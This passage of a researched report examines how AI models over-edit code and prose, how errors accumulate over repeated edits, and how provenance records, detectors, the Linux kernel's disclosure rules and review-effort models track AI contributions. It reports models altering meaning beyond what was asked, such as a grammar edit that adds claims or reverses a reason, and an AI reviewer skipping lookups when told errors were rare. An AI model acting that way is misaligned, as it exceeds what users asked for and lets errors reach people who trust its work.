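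The preference carried over to real bugs in Java programs, where the excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060 and the pass rate hardly changed. That pass rate was only about 7% because the model is small. The training did not harm general coding ability on a separate benchmark. Over-editing in code therefore seems to be largely a habit that developers can train out of a model. The evidence so far comes from short functions with small bugs, and a change that spans many files has no single known minimal fix to compare against.

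### Over-editing in prose

A test suite can't check edits to prose, and two editors may disagree about the minimal fix to a paragraph. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used human revision as the standard instead. They started from 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from an expert. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared the results with the students' second drafts.

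They used five kinds of request: a general revision, a minimal edit, a grammar correction, the completion of an essay from its first paragraph, and an expansion. They measured changes in meaning with embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a model produces from texts. Texts with similar content get similar lists, so the distance between the lists for two drafts gives a rough idea of how much the content has changed. The students' revisions shifted the embeddings slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in the same direction, towards a region that contained no student essays.

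Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models alter meaning even when the user asks only for minimal edits or grammar corrections. The evidence is much weaker for minimal edits than for grammar corrections, because the "minimal" prompt read "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which limits only the essay's length. On a measure of how much an essay's word frequencies changed, where zero means no change, students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and the models' "minimal" revisions averaged 0.57 to 0.62. This is good evidence of how models respond to requests to rewrite, but little evidence of how they respond to a request for the fewest possible changes.

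The models changed the essays much less when the prompt set a real limit by asking for grammar revisions. For GPT-5 mini working without the expert's comments, the average shift in the embeddings was 0.051 for grammar corrections, 0.240 for "minimal" edits and 0.361 for expansions. Adding the comments made the grammar shifts larger, roughly tripling them for GPT-5 mini when measured with a second embedding model. The comments often concerned the argument, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar.

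In one sample essay, the student's draft supported self-driving cars and conceded mainly that they were expensive and still in development. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit added worries about software failures, hacking and the loss of driving jobs. The student also added a passage about opponents' fears when revising, which suggests that the expert had asked for one and that the model may have been following the expert's comments rather than ignoring the request. Either way, a person who had asked for a grammar check would have ended up with new claims under her name.

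Other changes are harder to excuse. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, so the reason now undercut the conclusion. The edit also dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently. In the essay about distracted drivers, the "minimal" version changed a price of up to 100,000 dollars per vehicle to "tens of thousands of dollars". Both edited sentences read smoothly, so a signer who checked only for awkward prose would approve them. If a lawyer's brief quotes a judgment, even a harmless improvement to the quoted words would be an error.

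Embedding distance is a poor guide to changes like these. Claude Haiku moved the essays least of the three models, yet it was the one that reversed the student's reason. Swapping "perks" and "cons" keeps the subject and most of the vocabulary, so it may barely change the embedding, while a faithful paraphrase in a more formal style may change it a lot. The scale is also arbitrary, since the same grammar edits by GPT-5 mini gave an average shift of 0.013 on one embedding model and 0.051 on the other. The measure can show that models push many essays the same way, which is useful for studying style and emphasis, but it can't show how many essays ended up saying something the student did not mean. Counting those would require comparing the claims in each pair of drafts.

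### How errors build up over repeated edits

The experiments so far concern a single edit. In practice, a person may send the same document back to a model many times, with each edit starting from the previous output. DELEGATE-52, a test that Microsoft researchers published in April 2026, measures what happens to documents over repeated edits. It covers delegated work, which Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes as multi-step changes to important files with limited human verification between steps.

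The design does not require a correct answer to compare with. The model is told to transform a document and then to undo the transformation. For instance, it might split a list of expenses into separate files by category and then merge them back into one list. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original. The researchers ran ten such round trips in a row, or 20 interactions, and then compared the final document with the first. For each kind of document, they wrote a separate program that compares content and ignores differences in formatting. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including coding, crystallography and music notation.

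After 20 interactions, the three strongest models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had degraded an average of about 25% of the content. Results varied widely by type of document, and Microsoft reports an average loss of under 1% for Python code. Longer documents fared worse. GPT-5.4 preserved 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% of documents of about 10,000. The researchers tested four models with and without tools for running code and writing files, and all four did slightly worse with the tools. Results were much worse in a smaller trial with pictures, where the best image models scored about 30% after 20 interactions.

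About 80% of these losses came from occasional large failures, in which a strong model lost 10% or more of the score in a single round trip. In most round trips, the model returned the document almost intact. Spot checks are therefore unreliable, because someone who closely checks the first two or three edits will usually find nothing wrong.

The arithmetic of rare errors explains why they still matter. If each edit has a probability *p* of introducing a serious error, and the edits are independent, the chance of at least one serious error in *n* edits is

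$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each edit independently has a 2% chance of introducing an error, the chance of at least one error is 33% after 20 edits and 87% after 100. Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic, however. In DELEGATE-52, 13.9% of GPT-5.4's runs had a serious failure in the first round trip. If every later round trip had carried the same independent risk, 78% of the runs would have had one by the tenth, but only 55% did. Failures seem to cluster in certain documents and tasks, so a document that has come through several edits unharmed is somewhat less likely to be damaged by the next edit than a new document is.

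The 25% figure should not be applied directly to someone who has a model polish one paragraph at a time. Many of the tasks reorganise the entire document, and the researchers found that these did significantly more damage than local tasks, such as altering text in place, which is evidence in favour of small edits. The undo steps also add errors, and few people ask a model to reverse its work. Microsoft describes the test as a deliberate stress test with a simplified set of tools. It says commercial products can reduce the damage with verification loops and software built for a particular field. It puts the loss for strong models at 19% to 34%, and notes that the test did not measure whether users got what they wanted.

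The tested models are also no longer the newest, and the latest GPT model among them dates from March 2026. GPT scores had risen from 14.7% to 71.5% over the preceding 16 months, so current models probably lose less. That would lower *p* in the formula, but people who trust a better model may give it longer chains of edits.

Repeated editing also weakens the diff as a safeguard. If a reviewer misses a wrong figure when it first enters the document, the next diff will show it as unchanged text. The stronger models in DELEGATE-52 mostly corrupted content instead of deleting it, and a wrong number in the right place is harder to notice than a missing paragraph. Reviewers can catch such errors by comparing the current version with the last one a person checked in full, rather than the last one the model returned. This works well if each edit arrived as a patch, but if the model retyped the document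 every time, the wrong figure will be hidden among harmless rewording.

Office files contain more than visible text, so a text comparison can show no problems even when an edit has damaged the file. *DocOps* (2026), a test of AI agents on documents, spreadsheets and slides, reports that agents often made edits that looked plausible locally but broke something elsewhere in the file, such as a formula, a validation rule or a hidden sheet. For example, if an edit replaces the formula for a spreadsheet total with a fixed number, the total looks correct at first but becomes wrong when someone changes one of the figures above it.

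## Records of which part the AI made

A reviewer who has the original can compare it with the edited version to see what changed. Anyone else needs a record of which part the AI made, and that record can contain only what the tool or its user put into it. Photographs and other media have a detailed standard for such records, which includes a field for the exact coordinates of an edit. Software projects have long recorded who changed each line, but their developers are still arguing about how to record AI's contributions.

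### What a Content Credential contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes a standard for provenance records called Content Credentials. A credential is usually stored inside the image, PDF, audio or video file it describes, though software can also store it elsewhere. C2PA's July 2026 white paper, *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content*, explains how toolmakers can use the standard to label AI content.

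A credential consists of assertions, a claim and a signature. An assertion is a statement about the file, such as which software edited it and when. The claim lists the assertions, and the software signs the claim with a private key. If anyone alters the claim later, the signature no longer matches.

One assertion must contain a cryptographic hash, a short string that software computes from the file's data. Changing a single pixel changes the hash, so a validation program will detect if someone moves the credential to another picture or retouches the picture after signing. The software leaves out the bytes that hold the credential when it computes the hash, because a credential could not contain a hash of itself.

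When someone edits the file, the editing software adds a new credential and keeps the old one. The new credential identifies the earlier version as its parent, so a reader can follow the chain back to the camera.

Suppose a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard. The camera attaches a credential containing the camera's details, a thumbnail and the hash. She then opens the picture in an editor and uses generative AI to remove a tree from the background. In the white paper's example of this kind of edit, the record starts with an "opened" action that points to the parent image. An "edited" action follows ninety seconds later, with the name and version of the software.

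The "edited" action also has a source type, a code from a list maintained by the news industry's standards body. Here the code is "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia", which covers AI-generated content combined with other material. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions*, a guide for developers, gives inpainting as an example. The action also lists a region of interest, a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 high at coordinates (320, 85), with a note that the software removed a tree. Viewing software can draw that rectangle over the picture. On a 12-megapixel photograph, it would cover a little over 1% of the frame.

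The record for a fully generated image is simpler:

| Part of the record | Photograph with one regenerated region | Image generated from a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First action | Opened | Created |
| Parent | The camera's photograph | None |
| Source type | Composite that includes AI-generated content | Made entirely by a trained model |
| Region | 415 by 390 pixels at (320, 85) | None needed |

Either record can also include what the white paper calls the generation recipe: the prompt, any reference images, the random seed and other settings. For an inpainting edit, the recipe can include the mask, which would show the edit's exact shape instead of a rectangle around it. According to the white paper, prompts may contain personal information, so tools should get the writer's consent before storing them. A separate optional field describes how much human oversight the generation had. Its example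 value, "prompt_guided", describes how someone made the picture but isn't evidence that anyone checked it.

Records can mark regions in other media too. For a PDF with structure tags, the record can list paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section as AI-generated. If the PDF has no tags, the record gives a page number and a rectangle. For a video with a replaced face, the record gives a time span (32.5 to 47 seconds in the white paper's example) and a rectangle on the screen. An audio record can mark a four-second vocal phrase and identify its track.

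### What a valid credential can still get wrong

C2PA recommends recording the region but does not require it, because some tools, such as editors that follow a typed instruction, do not work in defined regions. If ChatGPT had attached a credential to the Westbrook police department's photograph, the credential could have labelled the picture as partly AI-generated without recording where it had changed. That label might have kept the department from denying that AI was involved, but it would not have shown anyone that the drug packaging was altered. Region data is easiest to get from tools that use a mask, where the person making the edit already knows the boundary.

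Even where a region exists, it only marks where the tool was supposed to work. Nothing in the white paper's examples requires the software to compare the result with the parent and confirm that the rest stayed the same. The hash doesn't help, because it is computed after the edit and so includes any damage outside the mask. A standard edit from the Inpainting Exchange tests, with its whole background redrawn, could have a valid credential containing a small rectangle. The link to the parent is more useful here than the rectangle, if the reader can get the parent at full size and subtract one picture from the other.

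Validation also doesn't establish that the statements are true. According to C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, the standard should establish only that the statements belong to the file, have the correct form and haven't been tampered with. To decide whether to believe them, a reader has to decide whether to trust the holder of the signing key, whom C2PA calls the signer. The signer is often not the person who approves or publishes the work. The editing program produces the signature, and C2PA's trust list covers certificates for hardware and software.

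The Content Authenticity Initiative advises developers to use the category "gathered" for information that a person typed in, which means that the credential includes it without attributing it to the holder of the signing key. The signature is therefore much better evidence that a particular program regenerated a region than that a particular person asked for it. A photographer can add her name through the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, an optional extension that lets a person or organisation prove control of a digital identity and bind it to the file. Without it, the record may lead only to a software company, whereas Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires a person who understood what the system could do.

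A credential can also be lost when a file's metadata is stripped or someone takes a screenshot. C2PA's implementation guidance discourages removing credentials entirely but acknowledges that stripping metadata is a current industry practice. Publishers may redact a credential, for example by archiving a detailed version and releasing a shorter one, but the claim must declare the redaction. The EU's labelling duties give AI companies a reason to mark their output, but for now readers can infer almost nothing about AI involvement from a missing credential.

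### Local watermarks and graded text detectors

An invisible watermark avoids the stripping problem because it is a faint pattern in the pixels themselves. C2PA's specification uses watermarks to recover lost credentials. Software reads an identifier from the picture and looks up the record in an online repository. This recovers the region data only if someone stored it there.

Some watermarks can mark a specific region of an image. In *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) trained one network to add the watermark and another to detect which pixels carry it. The second network also extracts a hidden 32-bit message, and it can recover different messages from different parts of one image. In tests on images of 256 by 256 pixels, it recovered messages from several regions, each no larger than a tenth of the image, with less than one wrong bit on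 average.

An editing tool could use this to mark only the patch it generated. A camera could instead mark the whole photograph, so that a later patch would show up as a hole in the pattern. However, a tenth of the picture is still more than twice the size of the median mask in Inpainting Exchange, and smaller patches have fewer pixels to carry the message. Marking the patch also requires the toolmaker's cooperation. If the next editor passes the whole picture through an autoencoder, the watermarked pixels are redrawn too, which may weaken the pattern.

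Text has no pixels to hold such a pattern, and pasting a paragraph into another document leaves any file-level record behind. Readers then have to rely on detectors, most of which sort text into human and AI writing. That works better for fully generated text than for a paragraph AI has only polished. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) built *EditLens* to estimate how heavily AI edited a text. They measured how far AI-edited texts differed from their human originals, then trained a model to predict that difference from the edited version alone.

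EditLens reached an F1 of 94.7% when sorting texts into two classes and 90.4% when distinguishing human, AI and mixed writing. These are good scores for a hard task, but a teacher or editor who used EditLens on hundreds of texts would still mislabel some writers. Other detectors do worse on light edits. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, found that existing detectors often flagged human text as AI-generated after minimal polishing and struggled to tell light polishing from heavy.

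The amount of AI editing is also the wrong thing to measure for some purposes. EditLens was trained on measures of similarity, so it would probably rate an edit as slight even if it reversed a single reason, as Claude Haiku's edit to the student's sentence about perks and cons did. EditLens also gives one estimate for a whole passage, so a lawyer who wants to know which sentence to recheck needs the earlier draft.

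### How version control attributes code

Most software projects use Git, a version-control system that stores a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit is a saved set of changes with an author, a date and a message. Programmers can use Git's "blame" command to trace any line of a file to the commit that last changed it. If a calculation turns out to be wrong, they can see who last changed that line, when, and what reason they gave.

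A commit's author may not have composed the code in it. An annotated copy of the Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* credits Dave Hansen with the title, the row of equals signs above it and even the blank line below it, all from the same commit. The annotation would look the same if he had pasted the text from a chatbot.

Over-editing also makes blame, the record of who last changed each line, less useful. Unchanged lines keep their earlier author, but any line the model rewords is attributed to whoever committed its version. In the off-by-one example, the minimal fix changes the attribution of one line, while GPT-5.4's version would attribute 60 lines to the person who committed it.

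Projects can note AI use in this record by commit or by line. A commit tag, such as "Assisted-by: LLM", is a line at the end of the commit message that covers every change in that commit. *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, covers ranges of lines. For each range, it records the file, the first and last line, the model, and a link to the conversation that produced the code. It also classes the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. A programmer can use blame to find the commit behind a line and then look up the matching trace. The trace exists only if the tool wrote it, and its line numbers are correct only for the version of the file it describes.

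### The Linux kernel's disclosure tag

The Linux kernel's developers tried a commit tag for disclosing AI use in 2026 and dropped it within the year. At their 2025 summit, maintainers (the developers who decide which changes go in) had agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. The written rule arrived with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The rule asked for an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI tool and the exact model version.

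Complaints about the model names followed. Christian Brauner, a maintainer, proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM" because he thought the longer form gave proprietary companies free advertising and reviewers little useful information. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated the change in July and mentioned that at least one maintainer was already stripping the tags from patches before applying them. A reply in an earlier mailing-list thread quotes a developer who had set up a script to delete the tags and keep the networking code's history free of "ads", while the writer of the reply had been changing them to "LLM". Some of the disclosures that contributors made under the rule therefore never reached the permanent record.

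The tag also carried too little detail to be very useful. Hildenbrand (2026), in a reply about removing the requirement, complained that a tag left him "clueless" about how the contributor had used an LLM, and that a missing tag left him unsure whether they had used one at all. In another message in that discussion, someone asked what level of assistance should count, and contrasted a patch that a model wrote in one attempt with one that a model wrote and a person then reviewed carefully. Both would have the same tag. In the thread that Corbet started, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested a fuller version, "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]", which lists the kinds of help but not which lines the LLM wrote.

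No one could enforce the tag either. In an exchange that Stoakes (2026) continued, Vlastimil Babka pointed out that a contributor who left it out could simply deny having used AI. A developer whom Hildenbrand was answering made a more modest case for the tag, saying that it let maintainers start a conversation with people who admitted using AI and gave them a rule to cite to people who did not.

By October, only about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh test version had the tag, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors did not know about the rule, and others ignored it. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the original rule, proposed removing it, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer who had supported the tag, changed his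 mind. At their summit in Prague on 8 October, maintainers decided to remove the requirement, and the kernel's current documentation no longer contains it.

The Linux kernel's general guidelines on generated content still ask contributors to be open about which tools they used, what they asked for, and "which portions of the content were affected by that tool". The request applies when a tool wrote a meaningful amount of a contribution, such as a new function that sorts a list. It doesn't cover spelling corrections, variable renaming, or the completion of names or trivial patterns. Slashdot's headline, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), therefore overstates what changed.

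The record of how a patch was made will probably move out of the changelog. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report from the summit that maintainers still want this information but no longer think the changelog needs to include it. The suggestion was to put it in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches to reviewers. Reviewers would see it there, but a programmer who traces a fault to one of those lines three years later will start from the commit and may have to search old email to learn that a model wrote it. LPAR objects that this makes it hard to tell whether AI code caused later defects, and also raises a copyright concern. The US Copyright Office expects applicants to claim only the human-authored portions of a mixed work, which is difficult if nobody recorded which portions those were.

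The rule on human responsibility has not changed. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. A human must review all the AI-generated code, add the line, and take full responsibility for the contribution. An assistant that finds a bug may write and test a fix, but it must never send anything itself. The kernel project therefore still has a reliable record of who is responsible for each change, even though it has given up on uniformly recording what the AI did.

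### Banning AI code or requiring an explanation

The QEMU project, which develops open-source software for emulating computer hardware, uses the same certificate of origin as the kernel but drew the opposite conclusion from it. In June 2025 the project adopted a policy of declining any contribution believed to include or derive from AI-generated content. It reasoned that the copyright and licence status of AI output was unsettled, so a contributor could not honestly certify the right to submit it. Contributors could still use AI for research or debugging as long as none of the output went into the contribution.

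If everyone obeyed a ban of this kind, the record would be simple because every line would be human-written. But the ban has the same weakness as the kernel's tag, since a contributor who lies about using AI looks just like one who did not use it. Lying is easier when AI generates only part of the code, because a reviewer may recognise a thousand generated lines by their style, but hardly anyone could recognise a single completed line. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, but gives no figures.

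The Linux kernel project instead tests whether contributors understand their work. Under its guidelines on tool-generated content, contributors should submit only what they understand and can defend. A maintainer with doubts may ask for a fuller explanation, demand extra tests, or reject the work. Understanding is harder to fake than a tag, at least in a live exchange with someone who knows the code. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued in October that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

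One example is a set of patches he had posted that month for an old performance problem. According to Slashdot, Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks himself. Reviewers then found a race condition, an error that depends on the timing of concurrent operations, and he passed the work to another kernel developer. Everyone knew that the patches were his and that AI had written them, but the reviewers still had to read the code to find the fault. An "Assisted-by: LLM" tag would have been accurate, but it would also have applied to a patch in which the model wrote only the tests.

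QEMU's rule more directly addresses the risk that a court will one day find infringing code in the project, because a competent explanation of the code is no defence against infringement. The kernel's rule is better suited to preventing code that nobody can maintain, because a person can fail to understand code from any source.

### One edit compared with many rounds

When an AI makes a single bounded edit, the record can be much more useful than the record of a fully generated picture. It can show which part the AI made, and the parent version shows what was there before. A fully generated picture has no human part to separate from the AI's, so its record is easy to get right but doesn't help a checker decide where to look.

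The advantage shrinks as edits accumulate. Suppose the photographer crops 200 pixels from the left of her picture and 50 from the top. The patch that began at (320, 85) now begins at (120, 35), so a program that uses the old coordinates will outline the wrong place. Positions given as percentages, which C2PA suggests for files that others may rescale, stay correct after resizing but not after cropping. Suppose she then adjusts the colours by hand and has the AI extend the sky over the top half of the patch. A complete chain of credentials can include all of these steps, but a reader can no longer tell from one rectangle which part the AI made. The chain may also become incomplete. The C2PA white paper describes software that prunes or summarises part of a file's history and keeps only a general AI label for that part.

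Records of who wrote code lose detail in a similar way. Suppose a model writes a 40-line function, a developer rewrites a dozen lines, and a second model reorganises the result. Line-level attribution can then either credit the last editor or use a category such as "mixed", which is accurate but nearly useless. The kernel's guidelines call for the prompts themselves if the code came from one prompt or a short set, but allow a summary for a longer session, so some detail is lost. The record of a work's origin can therefore be more exact when a model generated it in one attempt than when a person and a model built it together over a long session.

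Saving each version separately would preserve most of the information that the labels lose, because anyone could later compare the AI's output with the human's edits. Some police forces keep the first AI draft of a report for this reason. Git stores every commit but not any exchanges with a model between commits, and most word processors keep less than Git does. People also have to choose to save a version, and they are least likely to do so for the smallest edits. The kernel's rules exempt trivial completions from disclosure because documenting each one would take more effort than it is worth. Hundreds of these completions can therefore add up to most of a file without breaking any rule or leaving a trace of AI in the file's history.

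## How checking effort grows with the size of the AI's contribution

A reviewer can use a record to see where an AI worked, but she still has to find any errors there herself. A smaller AI contribution gives her less to read, but whether it leaves fewer errors in the finished work depends on how long she searches and whether the errors are in the part she searches.

### A model of checking time

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. Suppose an AI draft of a legal brief may contain one serious error, such as an invented citation. If the error is there, the chance that the lawyer finds it within *V* minutes is

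$$s(V) = 1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$$

Here κ (kappa) is the average time she needs to find an error that is present. The formula comes from search theory, which B. O. Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s. It assumes that as long as she hasn't found the error, each further minute gives her the same chance of finding it. If κ is 5 minutes, her chance of having found the error is 63% after 5 minutes, 86% after 10 and 95% after 15.

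At some point another minute of checking costs more than it saves. The model locates that point from four quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Probability that the draft contains an error | 10% |
| κ | Average minutes to find an error that is there | 5 |
| *R* | Minutes to repair an error she finds | 10 |
| *c* | Minutes somebody loses if the error escapes, meaning that it stays in the finished brief | 600 |

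The lawyer wants to minimise her checking time plus the expected cost of an error, whether she finds it or not:

$$V + q\,[\,s(V)\,R + (1 - s(V))\,c\,]$$

Catching an error saves *c* − *R* minutes. Checking pays only if the error rate is above a threshold, *q*†, and above that threshold the best checking time is *V*\*:

$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R} \qquad\qquad V^{*} = \kappa \,\ln\frac{q}{q^{\dagger}}$$

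With the example values, *q*† is 5/590, or 0.85%. The lawyer should check for about 12.3 minutes, which is 5 × ln(0.10/0.0085). She will find a little over nine in ten of the errors, and 0.85% of her briefs will still go out with an error.

The escape rate equals the threshold because she stops searching once the chance that an unfound error remains drops to *q*†. That stopping point is the same however error-prone the original draft was. If a better AI made errors in only 1% of drafts, she would check for about 50 seconds and let through the same 0.85%. In this model, better AI saves time without making the finished work more accurate, until its error rate falls below *q*† and she stops checking.

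Lijo calls the model stylised. It allows at most one error that matters per draft and assumes that repairs introduce no new errors. It also assumes that the checker decides in advance how long to look, knows the true error rate, and gives full weight to a missed error even when someone else bears the consequences. When Lijo tried search curves in which the chance of finding an error rises or falls over time, the logarithmic rule no longer held. The minutes in the example are therefore only illustrative, and real reviews can take much longer. In OpenAI's GDPval, a test of models on professional tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Even if the AI produced a perfect draft instantly, an expert who reviewed every draft would work less than four times as fast as one doing the tasks unaided.

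### Splitting the same output into ten edits

This report uses Lijo's formulas below to calculate how the size of the AI's contribution affects checking, a question Lijo does not address.

Suppose the AI still writes the whole brief but delivers it in ten equal pieces, and the lawyer checks each one separately. An error in a piece takes a tenth as long to find (κ = 0.5 minutes) and is a tenth as likely to be there (*q* = 1%). The costs of a repair and of an escape stay the same. For each piece,

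$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{0.5}{590} \approx 0.085\% \qquad\qquad V^{*} = 0.5 \,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.00085} \approx 1.23 \text{ minutes}$$

Checking all ten pieces takes 12.3 minutes in total, and their escapes add up to 0.85%. Both totals match those for the undivided draft because *q* and *q*† shrink together.

If the AI writes only one of the ten pieces, and the lawyer's other nine are correct, she spends 1.23 minutes checking and 0.085% of her briefs go out with an error, both a tenth of the figures for when the AI writes all ten. In this model, the gain comes entirely from the AI writing less, so a programmer who accepts a file as two hundred small completions has as much to check and misses as many errors as one who accepts it all at once.

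The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly through the text, that search time is proportional to length, and that the lawyer can judge each piece by itself. It also assumes that she stays equally alert and loses no time starting each new check. It leaves out the hours she spends writing the other nine pieces, which will usually far exceed the eleven minutes of checking she saves, so shorter checks alone usually won't make partial generation faster overall.

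### What breaks the proportional rule

The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the other example values the same. The checker always makes the best choice given her beliefs.

| Who writes what, and what goes wrong | Minutes of checking | Expected escapes per work |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes everything; nothing else changes | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| AI writes everything; errors in the second half take twice as long to find | 15.0 | 1.3% |
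| AI writes everything in ten pieces; a fifth of the errors are conflicts between pieces | 11.2 | 2.8% |
| AI writes one piece of ten; nothing else changes | 1.2 | 0.085% |
| AI writes one piece; the checker thinks it ten times safer than it is | 0.08 | 0.85% |
| AI writes one piece; a tenth of its errors fall outside it | 1.2 | 0.18% |
| AI writes one piece; the human's nine are just as error-prone, and nobody checks them | 1.2 | 9.1% |

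Small edits are less tiring to check than one long draft, as long as the checker rests between them. Checking ten in a row will tire her about as much as checking the long draft. Small edits also take extra effort that the model doesn't include, because she has to recall the surrounding work each time she starts again.

Reading the whole work together helps catch conflicts between its parts. One section of a brief may say that a contract ended in March while another counts damages from May, and each section looks fine alone. A brief with ten sections has 45 pairs of sections that could conflict. If the AI wrote only one section, nine of those pairs include it, and the lawyer wrote the other section in each pair.

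Over-trust could easily cancel the benefit of a small edit. A lawyer who skims one AI paragraph because it is short, and believes it is ten times safer than it is, lets through as many errors as a careful colleague who checks an entire AI draft. Lijo shows that a checker who underestimates the error rate by a factor of *m*, but still checks a little, loses κ(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes overall. On the full ten-piece draft with *m* = 10, she spends 11.5 fewer minutes checking, but the net loss to everyone is 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold would lose only 7 minutes.

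Lijo tested whether an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, would over-trust short financial briefs containing nine figures each. He planted a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. When he told the reviewer the true rate, it caught every wrong figure. When he told it 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the 40. Warning it that the 3% was unverified hardly helped. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the failures came from not looking up those lines. This is good evidence that over-trust lets errors through by reducing checking, but people may react differently to a stated error rate.

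The same experiment suggests that small edits have an advantage the formula doesn't capture, which is that a reviewer can check everything in them. Nine lookups covered every figure, and a reviewer that made all nine caught every planted error. Under the formula's exponential curve, no amount of checking reaches certainty. Someone can verify all of the three figures or two citations in a small edit, but checking everything is rarely practical for a twenty-page draft.

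Even if only one error in ten falls outside the edit's boundary, the checker will miss roughly twice as many errors unless they compare the complete old and new versions.

The human's own errors matter most in the table. A lawyer who carefully checks only the AI's paragraph can send out a worse brief than a colleague who has the AI write everything and checks all of it. If the lawyer instead makes a tenth as many errors per page as the AI and checks the whole brief, she needs only 2.0 minutes, but her escapes are back at 0.85% because the model assigns less checking wherever errors are rare. To let fewer errors through, she has to check for longer than the model assigns or write pages with an error rate below the threshold.

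### Change size in code review

Software projects record the size of each proposed change and how reviewers responded. The advice to keep changes small is much older than coding agents, but the evidence for it was mixed. Farrag (2026) summarises several of the older studies in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*. Bacchelli and Bird reported in 2013 that reviewers at Microsoft struggled most with understanding a change. In 2015, Bosu and colleagues found that a smaller share of review comments at Microsoft was useful when a change touched more files. This fits the idea that reviewers tire, though they may also know less about the additional files. Beller and colleagues (2014) studied two open-source projects and found that in one of them, review led to more changes in larger tasks.

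*Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found that smaller pull requests did not clearly merge faster. The rank correlation between a pull request's size and its time to merge was only 0.26, where 1 is a perfect match. Earlier studies had contradicted one another on this.

AI agents have since greatly increased the amount of code to review. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. Ghostty, a terminal program, now automatically closes pull requests from contributors no maintainer has vouched for. AI-assisted contributions also tend to be larger than human ones. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found that they add more lines in more files, and that commits adding one to five lines were 36% less common among them.

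*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful comparison with human work. It matches 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in early 2025, across 157 projects, with 567 that the same developers wrote without it in the same projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Among the merged ones, the median time to merge was 1.23 hours with Claude Code and 1.04 hours without it, and just over half of each group needed no revision.

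Size might explain some of the seven-point gap. The median Claude Code pull request added 48 lines, against 24 for the median human one. In a sample of merged pull requests, 40% of the Claude Code ones served more than one purpose, against 12% of the human ones. One maintainer rejected a large pull request "in favor of smaller, more focused PRs to make reviews more manageable". Excessive size was the stated reason for only three of the 92 rejections, but 59 had no stated reason, so the true number could be much higher.

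In *The Dose Makes the Agent*, Destefanis and colleagues (2026) borrow the dose-response curve from medicine and treat the size of a change as the dose. According to Farrag, they related size to the probability of a merge and to friction during review, and found a negative relation for every agent. Because the relation holds within each agent, differences between agents alone cannot explain it, but it could still arise because large changes tackle harder problems. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) likewise found that unmerged agent pull requests changed more lines and files, but they also failed more automatic checks, and each additional failure lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%.

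Size seems to predict review effort better than it predicts whether a change will be accepted. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, studied 33,707 agent pull requests and measured effort by counting reviews and comments. Size correlated with effort at about 0.6. Within each size range, their full model, which also used details such as file types, flagged the fifth of changes it predicted would take the most effort. Only 3.5% of the flagged changes under 51 lines took a lot of effort to review, compared with 50% of those between 124 and 324 lines.

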